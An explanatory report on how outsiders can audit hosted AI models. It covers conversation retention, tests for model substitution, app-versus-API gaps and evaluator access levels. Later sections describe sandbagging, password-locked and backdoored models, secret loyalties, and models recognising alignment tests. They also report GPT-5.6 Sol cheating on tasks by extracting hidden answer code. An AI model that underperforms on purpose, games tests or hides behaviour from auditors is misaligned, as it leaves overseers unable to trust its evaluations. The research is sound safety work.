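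Where Anthropic does hold the data, its staff can't read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can get audit logs of this access. No outside overseer has a regular role in this process. Even the European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models, under *Article 92*, covers access to the model and not to customers' conversations.

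### Clio: studying conversations without reading them

Providers also want to know what people do with their models in general, which doesn't require anyone to identify a user. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in a 2024 paper. It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as its topic, leaving out private details.
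2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify a person.
5. Analysts browse the groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

To test Clio, the researchers made almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They then ran it on a million real conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Building web and mobile apps was the largest category, at over 10%, followed by education at about 7% and business strategy at nearly 6%.

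Clio was also useful for safety. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that wrote spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the conversations were similar enough to reveal the network. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who uploaded their own CVs and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, and had missed some harmful material when Claude was translating it.

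The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare events. At the earlier example's rate of one malicious request in 100,000, a million conversations would contain about ten malicious ones. If a few accounts sent them all, Clio would probably discard the group or merge it into a larger, more benign one. Clio also can't show what someone did with an answer after leaving the chat. It can't cover conversations the provider never kept, and Anthropic excluded customers with zero retention from its safety investigations with Clio.

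Anthropic chooses the questions and publishes the results, which is a further problem for outsiders. An academic who doubts the 10% figure cannot run Clio on the same conversations. Anthropic could let researchers submit questions and receive only the group summaries, similar to the arrangement Shevlane proposed for models. Not doing so seems a missed opportunity, because users would lose little privacy beyond what they have already lost to Clio.

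### The New York Times order

A court can override a provider's deletion promises. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers suing OpenAI had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats.

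The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had no part in the dispute, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. The order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and it did not affect business customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Organisations with special contracts therefore had the strongest privacy protection, while individual users could not stop OpenAI from keeping chats they had deleted, even about subjects as private as an illness.

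The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and the court approved this in October 2025. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats stopped on 26 September, except for accounts the Times had identified. Chats it had already set aside remained available for the case. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

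The newspapers needed OpenAI's chat logs because they were the only full record of what its model had told people, but a sample could have met most of that need from the start. If one chat in 100,000 reproduced an article, 20 million random chats would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7%. But the sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, so it lacked chats that users had deleted before the order. A court worried about those could have told OpenAI to preserve only a random 1% of deleted chats.

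### Record-keeping under the EU's AI Act

The preservation order came after the dispute had begun. The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping before any dispute arises, but only for *high-risk* systems, which include those that sort job applications or assess people's credit but not ordinary chatbots.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever designs the system | It must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
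| 19 | The system's provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Article 12 requires the logged events to help people recognise when the system presents a risk, follow its performance after sale and monitor its use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the log must also show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

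These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

The Act uses "provider" differently, to mean the company that puts the high-risk system on the market under its own name. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on GPT-6, the firm will usually be the provider and OpenAI its supplier. The firm therefore can't rely on OpenAI's abuse logs, which OpenAI normally deletes after 30 days, about five months before the Act's minimum retention period ends. The firm must still keep logs if it uses OpenAI's zero data retention, because it controls the logs of its own tool.

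The Act requires a record of events but, outside the biometric cases, doesn't specify what each entry must contain. A recruitment tool could log the time, the model version and each applicant's score, and leave out the text that the model read and wrote. That would protect applicants' privacy and might satisfy Article 12. But a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination couldn't use the log to find out why they got their score.

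## Whether users can tell which model answered and under what instructions

The model version in a recruitment tool's log is just the name the provider reported. The firm that built the tool can't see the machine that scored an applicant, and the provider can change several things on that machine without changing the address, the model name or the format of the answers.

| What can change | A common reason for changing it |
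|---|---|
| Model version | The provider has retrained the model, or has pointed a name ending in "latest" at a newer one |
| Numerical precision | Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 (*quantization*) halves the memory the weights need |
| Sampling settings | A lower temperature makes answers more predictable |
| System prompt | The company wants a different tone or has found a fault |
| Filters | A new kind of misuse has appeared |
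| Routing | Sending some requests to another model saves money, relieves busy machines or limits misuse |

Most of these changes have innocent uses, but any of them can invalidate an earlier test. Some happen by accident or without authorisation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

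### How Claude Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers blocked suspected distillation and requests about biology and offensive cybersecurity. Blocked requests could go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, with a visible notice. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that API customers had to ask for this fallback in every request. The response then named Opus 4.8 as the model that had answered. Customers who hadn't asked for the fallback got a refusal that usually named the category.

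A customer's program could still miss the switch, because after one message fell back, later messages in the conversation could go straight to Opus 4.8 with no marker in the content of the answers. Bricken and colleagues therefore tell developers to rely on the usage record, which lists every model that handled the request. A tester who recorded only the model they had requested could publish a cybersecurity score for Fable 5 that mostly measured Opus 4.8.

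Ordinary programming tests could also be affected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that a classifier added that month flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The fallback model has also changed. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5.

Anthropic handled frontier AI development very differently. When its safeguards detected such work, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, they weakened Fable 5's answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which described the intervention as "not visible to the user" and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers reacted angrily and that Anthropic apologised the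 day after the launch and promised to make these safeguards visible.

An outsider would have struggled to discover this. A random sample of 200 requests would have had only about a 6% chance of including even one that was affected. Someone who already suspected which subject was affected could have asked only about that subject, but would have needed unweakened answers for comparison. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was the obvious source for these, but Anthropic had released it only to a few partners.

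### Testing an endpoint against a reference copy

With an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can produce the answers for comparison. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the endpoint, and ten from a reference copy with the same settings.
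3. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

Their distance depends on how often answers to the same prompt match. In simplified form, it is

*D* = *A*(reference, reference) + *A*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2*A*(reference, endpoint)

where *A* is the average share of positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions, two endpoint answers at 34%, and one of each at 25%. Then *D* is 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.50, or 0.14. If the endpoint ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero.

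To find out whether 0.14 is large, the tester can pool all the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate *D*. If eight of 1,000 such shuffles give 0.14 or more, chance would produce a distance that large only about 0.8% of the time, and the tester can reasonably conclude that the endpoint differs from the reference.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that nine companies were running in summer 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Although they accepted either of two common precisions as legitimate, 11 endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

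This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Its answers varied less than the reference answers, which a different sampling setting could also cause. A pass is weak evidence too. Together AI passed every test although it had disclosed that it used quantization. (Liang co-founded that company, and the paper states that he did the work in his Stanford role.)

### Partial substitution and honest differences

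A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. If a share *ρ* of them comes from another model, the expected value of *D* is *ρ*² times what it would be for a complete swap, so replacing 20% of the answers leaves only 4% of the distance. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that when a fifth of the answers came from a quantized copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider.

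They also found that simpler checks are easy to defeat. Asking a model its name fails if the system prompt includes an instruction to give a different one, and a provider that recognises a well-known benchmark can send only the benchmark's questions to the real model.

Honest providers cause the opposite difficulty, because they choose different temperatures and system prompts and rarely document them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with both problems by examining answers one at a time. It calculates how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

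*z* = Σₜ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the negative log-probability of the token at position *t*, *H*ₜ is its average under the model, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. They then count the answers that still score above 3 and compare that with the real model's count under a range of legitimate settings.

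The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints presumed honest. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated cases. Gao's test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected no substitutions in the cases tried when they were required to tolerate the same honest settings.

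However, *API-TAIL* performed poorly in one case where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, at the same size and on its developer's own platform. It never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. Such a swap probably saves a provider little money, so this matters less for fraud than for researchers who need to know exactly which version they tested.

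### Closed models have no reference copy

All these tests need the weights of the claimed model. For closed models, an auditor can sometimes use the developer's API as the reference and test resellers against it. *KBF* (2026) does this by comparing the limits of the two endpoints' knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

Resellers need checking. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. These services are popular where OpenAI and others don't sell access. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. The identity check suggests which model is answering but can't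 prove it, and the other 14 services may be better or worse. Still, some published findings about the safety of a named model may actually be about a different model.

Nobody outside the company has a reference against which to check the developer's own endpoint. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify hosted models from their reasoning summaries alone, because most other methods assume access that customers lack. A more established method is to compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, asked for one token back, and tracked the log-probabilities for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every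 hour this way costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's method.

This method works only where the API returns log-probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did so. It also can't show what changed or whether the first version was the advertised one. When the researchers asked companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

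### The app and the API under one name

Most people use a chatbot through its app, while researchers usually test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the app and the API to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They switched off memory and, where they could, web search. Across nine benchmarks, the API's answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API.

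The gap between API and app scores sometimes changed which model ranked higher. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). A school that used the API scores to choose the less biased chatbot for its pupils would have picked the one that did worse in the app.

Hidden system prompts are an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the app's and the API's scores. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the apps' prompts to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent from one run to the next as the app's, but reduced the average absolute difference in scores only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing the temperature and reasoning settings didn't explain the difference either,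 and they couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model.

Differences can be much larger in long, personal conversations. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a second model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns. In the app, GPT-4o referred this user to outside help 40 times as often as through the API. The API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

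An audit that used only the API would therefore have made GPT-4o look worse than it was in the app, and GPT-5 look better, so auditors can't apply one standard correction. These results come from only 56 conversations, and the API requests went through another company, OpenRouter. But the results concern the behaviour that matters most to vulnerable users, and OpenAI had offered these API models specifically for studying how the app behaves.

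The sources behind an answer can also differ between the app and the API. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared product recommendations from the two and found no website in common in 60.9% of ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of Gemini pairs.

An API test is still appropriate for a business that builds on the API. Claims about the answers consumers get require testing the app, which is slow and may break the provider's terms of service. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, collecting the 30,000 samples needed to look for an answer that appears once in 10,000 responses would take 25 days.

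### Paying for tokens nobody can count

Customers also have to trust the provider's count of reasoning tokens, because the provider charges for them as output but withholds the text to deter copying. *CoIn* (2025) found that reasoning often takes at least ten times as many tokens as the answer. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, a 300-token answer with 3,000 tokens of reasoning costs 6.6 cents, but the answer the customer can read accounts for only 0.6 cents. If the provider overstated the reasoning tokens by a fifth, the bill would rise by 18%. A single customer would hardly notice, because the length of the reasoning varies so much.

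There seems to be no public evidence that a major provider has overstated its count of hidden reasoning tokens, and one caught doing so would lose far more than it gained. But the proposed checks are weak. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the count from outside, which could expose a gross exaggeration. *CoIn* would have a third party verify the count without revealing the text. *Token Inflation* (2026) objects that auditors often depend on evidence from the provider they are checking, and describes ways to manipulate existing methods. A provider could also make the model write useless extra reasoning, a possibility that *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) raises, and the customer would then overpay even though the count was accurate.

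### What could replace the reference copy

The easiest improvement is a fixed, dated version name, which at least commits the provider to keeping the model the same until it withdraws that version. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which compared health answers from ChatGPT and the API, could use a dated version of GPT-5.4 but had to reach GPT-5.3 Instant through a name ending in "latest". Such names are risky for research because the model behind them can change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's "latest" endpoint with August results from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by one of the co-authors. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

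Published system prompts would let researchers rerun a test under the app's instructions and see when those instructions changed. But readers would have to trust that the app was using the published text, and the experiment with circulated prompts suggests that the text alone wouldn't make the API behave like the app.

A provider could also sign each response, as ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. The signature would cover the prompt, the answer, the model version and a hash of the system prompt (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text). A reseller couldn't forge the signature, so signing would largely solve the problem of fake models on unofficial services. A provider could still sign a false statement, but customers and courts would then have firm evidence of what it had claimed.

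*Attested hardware* could let users check the claim itself. Some recent chips can run a model inside a protected area that even the machine's owner can't alter unnoticed. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The user's program compares this hash with a published one. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the method also works for closed models. If an outside evaluator had tested the model with that hash, users would know that the results applied to the model answering them.

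Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. With 64 requests at once, the chip produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, about 3% fewer. This small loss is encouraging, but the model fit on one chip, and the largest commercial models need many. The alternative, a purely mathematical proof, is much slower. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

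Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the provider adds the system prompt or filters the answer outside it, the hash will still match even if the instructions change. To prevent this, the measured software would need to include those steps. It could also count the reasoning tokens. Users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and an independent party would have to inspect the software to confirm it does what the provider says.

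## What outside researchers can establish with different kinds of access

Even if attested hardware proved which model had answered, an outside researcher would still have to find out what that model can do. A single good answer shows that the model has an ability, but a bad answer may mean that the model lacks the ability, refuses to use it, needs a different prompt or is deliberately underperforming.

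### Why a failed search proves little

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well on typical prompts, and possesses it if at least one reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as one containing a French–English dictionary in a test of translating French words, doesn't count.

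To show that a model lacks an ability, a researcher would have to rule out every reasonable prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such prompts.

Researchers can instead test a random sample of prompts. If a model fails on all 300 prompts drawn at random from a collection, it probably succeeds on fewer than 1% of that collection. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and they need only one that works. Che and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour that testers find by prompting as a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

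### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level before. The last column gives a question that the extra access can help answer.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the company tells the evaluator | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model before release, read its raw reasoning, switch filters off, use a version that doesn't refuse | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how well the filters perform | Was a failure just a refusal? |
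| AL2 | Fine-tune on their own data, see log-probabilities, change how the model picks tokens | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of the company's own tests | Does a little training bring out a hidden ability? |
| AL3 | Read and change activations, see gradients, fine-tune with their own training objective | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | Do the model's internal values contain something its answers leave out? |

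AL1 is black-box access, but it offers much more than a customer account, including a *helpful-only* model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. If the released model fails a task and the helpful-only version succeeds, the failure was probably a refusal. If both fail, the evaluator still can't tell whether the cause is a lack of ability, a poor prompt or *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance in a test.

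The first two levels allow at least 20 working days, and the third allows more. Evaluators need time to use the rest of their access. In a week, they can run tests they already have but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed.

Information about a model can't replace access to it either. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, can be very hard to find from outputs, even for someone with the full training dataset. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 for the largest increases in ability or when a release decision depends on the result. They think companies could offer AL2 now.

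### Recovering an ability hidden behind a password

To test whether deeper access helps, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each short answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject usually recovered performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

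But training on demonstrations did little unless they covered a subject in the locked set, where the model's abilities were hidden. An evaluator who would rather not write out correct steps for making a weapon therefore can't assume that harmless examples will work instead.

The quality of the demonstrations also limited performance. Examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised performance above Llama's own level but often left it far below the hidden level, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. This is a serious problem for anyone testing a model that may be better at the task than they are.

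Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning to recover a model's hidden abilities. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and did this 50 times, for 32,000 solutions in all. This recovered most of the coding ability. It worked less well for mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that training had few correct solutions to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies the possibility that a model causes the same problem deliberately, by recognising this kind of training as a test and concealing its abilities throughout.

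### Checking whether dangerous knowledge is gone

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and outsiders want to know whether it is gone. Che and colleagues studied 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, covering eight methods of removing knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They attacked each version in 11 ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

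The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about this knowledge, for which guessing would score about 25%.

| Removal method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

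A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting worked almost perfectly. But the model still had nearly all the knowledge, or was very close to having it.

The fine-tuning examples were biology papers, but learning the subject again from them probably explains little of the result. For six of the eight methods, one training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, and so few examples are unlikely to have contained that many of the answers.

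On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues also tried an unpublished prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 versions. Including attacks on weights and activations modestly improved predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would do, from a correlation of 0.77 to 0.83.

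Tamper attack resistance was the only method that largely withstood fine-tuning, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of written answers from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

These experiments used versions of a single small model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. A successful attack on the weights is better evidence of what a thief or a customer with a fine-tuning endpoint could do than of what an ordinary customer could do with a prompt.

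### When deeper access disappointed

Detecting that a model is hiding an ability is harder than recovering the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by researchers at UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two using transcripts, prompts and *probes*, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's activations.

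It classified one of the five models correctly, when random guessing would have averaged two and a half. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

The first team had given the honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, which triggered the probes. Training on one correct demonstration brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so evaluators can't conclude from a higher score alone that a model underperformed deliberately. Evaluators who only want to know what a model can do can still train every model briefly and report the higher score.

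Even the success with one demonstration may overstate how well these methods work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that prompting and training easily unlock password-locked models, and introduces test models that better resist both. The methods may have succeeded on the older models mainly because the locks were weak.

Some audits look for hidden behaviour rather than hidden ability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The models would not admit to the behaviour when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

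| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model suggesting varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed control over the format of the text but no access to the model's internals. OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking that control away from customers. Losing raw completions and prefilling may hinder an investigator like this one more than never having had access to the activations.

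White-box tools did help on some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The agent often underused its tools or mistook noise for evidence, so a more skilled investigator might get more out of them. Activations can contain information that a model's answers don't. In an example from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model tells a user that it has no information about their gender, while its activations strongly indicate "female". Finding a reliable way to extract such information is difficult. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

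Sometimes auditors most need a fact that no amount of access to the model is likely to provide. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five prompting methods on models trained to secretly serve someone's interests. None detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what condition activated it. Detection rose modestly once they knew whom the model served. Each rate came from only 30 answers, so a method with a true detection rate of nearly 10% could still have scored zero. Even so, a tip from an employee about whom the model served might have helped these auditors more than thousands of extra prompts.

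### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators of closed models have had access to raw reasoning and to versions with fewer safeguards, usually for a short time. The cases below come from Charnock and colleagues, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), and OpenAI's notice about cybersecurity tests (2026).

| Evaluator | What it tested | What it received |
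|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | About a week or less with the model |
| UK AISI and CAISI, its US counterpart | OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Several versions of the filters, with details of their design and known weaknesses |
| METR | The most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI |
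| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model and a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | The model with its cybersecurity filters off |

Access to a model's raw reasoning has already changed how evaluators interpret a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered nearly everything correctly, so its answers gave no sign of sandbagging. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it knew this was a test of its alignment in 52% of samples, compared with 0% of samples without the threat. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have found the result more reassuring than it was.

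Deeper access doesn't make a test reliable if its tasks are flawed. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, although it had access to the model's raw reasoning and a version of the model with fewer restrictions. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

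METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model behaved better, outsiders would have to ask whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks the usual pre-release tests can't settle that, because finding the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

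Contracts limit what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract terms that treat anything an evaluator discovers using an unreleased model as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its GPT-5.6 Sol review only for confidential material, and the review's conclusions were not changed. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the review as formal oversight. That right matters most before release, when a warning could still affect the decision to release the model.

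### What the standards ask for

AEF-1, a 2025 standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested. It also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, training information, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where these are relevant. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't specify how much access is enough for a given claim.

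The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. The access it recommends depends on the purpose of the assessment. Assessors who check a company's own tests may need the model, the methods and the results, while those who apply their own methods usually need more hands-on time with the model. The Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for some independent tests, and that a version with less safety training could help. The experiments with password-locked models suggest that such access won't be enough to determine whether a model has hidden capabilities.

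OpenAI's playbook mostly covers what evaluators should report: the claim they are testing, the exact system, the tools, the computing budget, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and sandbagging. These are good requirements, because the budget alone can change a result. When UK AISI raised the token budget in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI rightly asks evaluators to call a score that is still rising at the budget limit a lower bound.

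In the playbook, OpenAI says it gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, and provides reasoning traces where evaluators need them to assess deception. It doesn't promise access to log-probabilities, fine-tuning or activations. An evaluator could follow every recommendation in the playbook and still be unable to run the tests that worked best in Che and colleagues' experiments.

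In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance based on how much auditors have to take on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Their auditors would also examine the company as a whole, for example by interviewing staff and reviewing records of how it made decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally.

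### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers have only a customer account, and its terms of use may forbid the requests a safety test requires. Because their tests can look just like attacks, the provider may close the account during a study. There seem to be no public figures on how often this happens.

Researchers have proposed *safe harbours* to protect this work. A legal safe harbour would shield people who test in good faith from lawsuits, and a technical one would stop providers from suspending their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports wide support for both among speakers at a workshop that year. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that existing law covers testing for security flaws but needs to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Nicholas Carlini,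 who led the work on extracting models' last layers, said that a flaw in a model's API can affect every business that uses it, and that there was no settled rule about whom to tell.

Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbour needs conditions. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practice, and want people harmed by an audit to have a remedy. Requiring researchers to register their accounts would help providers recognise them, but it would also let providers treat those accounts differently from everyone else's. A researcher could instead leave a dated test plan with their university and produce it only if the provider closed the account. The provider then wouldn't know in advance which accounts were being used for testing, but closing an account would still stop the study until someone read the researcher's appeal.

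Some researchers can't afford to run tests that the rules allow. OpenAI offers all its contracted assessors compensation, which can include API credits, and no payment depends on the results. Researchers without a contract or free credits pay the ordinary price. Credits from the provider would let more of them run large tests, but a group that relied on the credits would have a reason to avoid upsetting the company that renews them.

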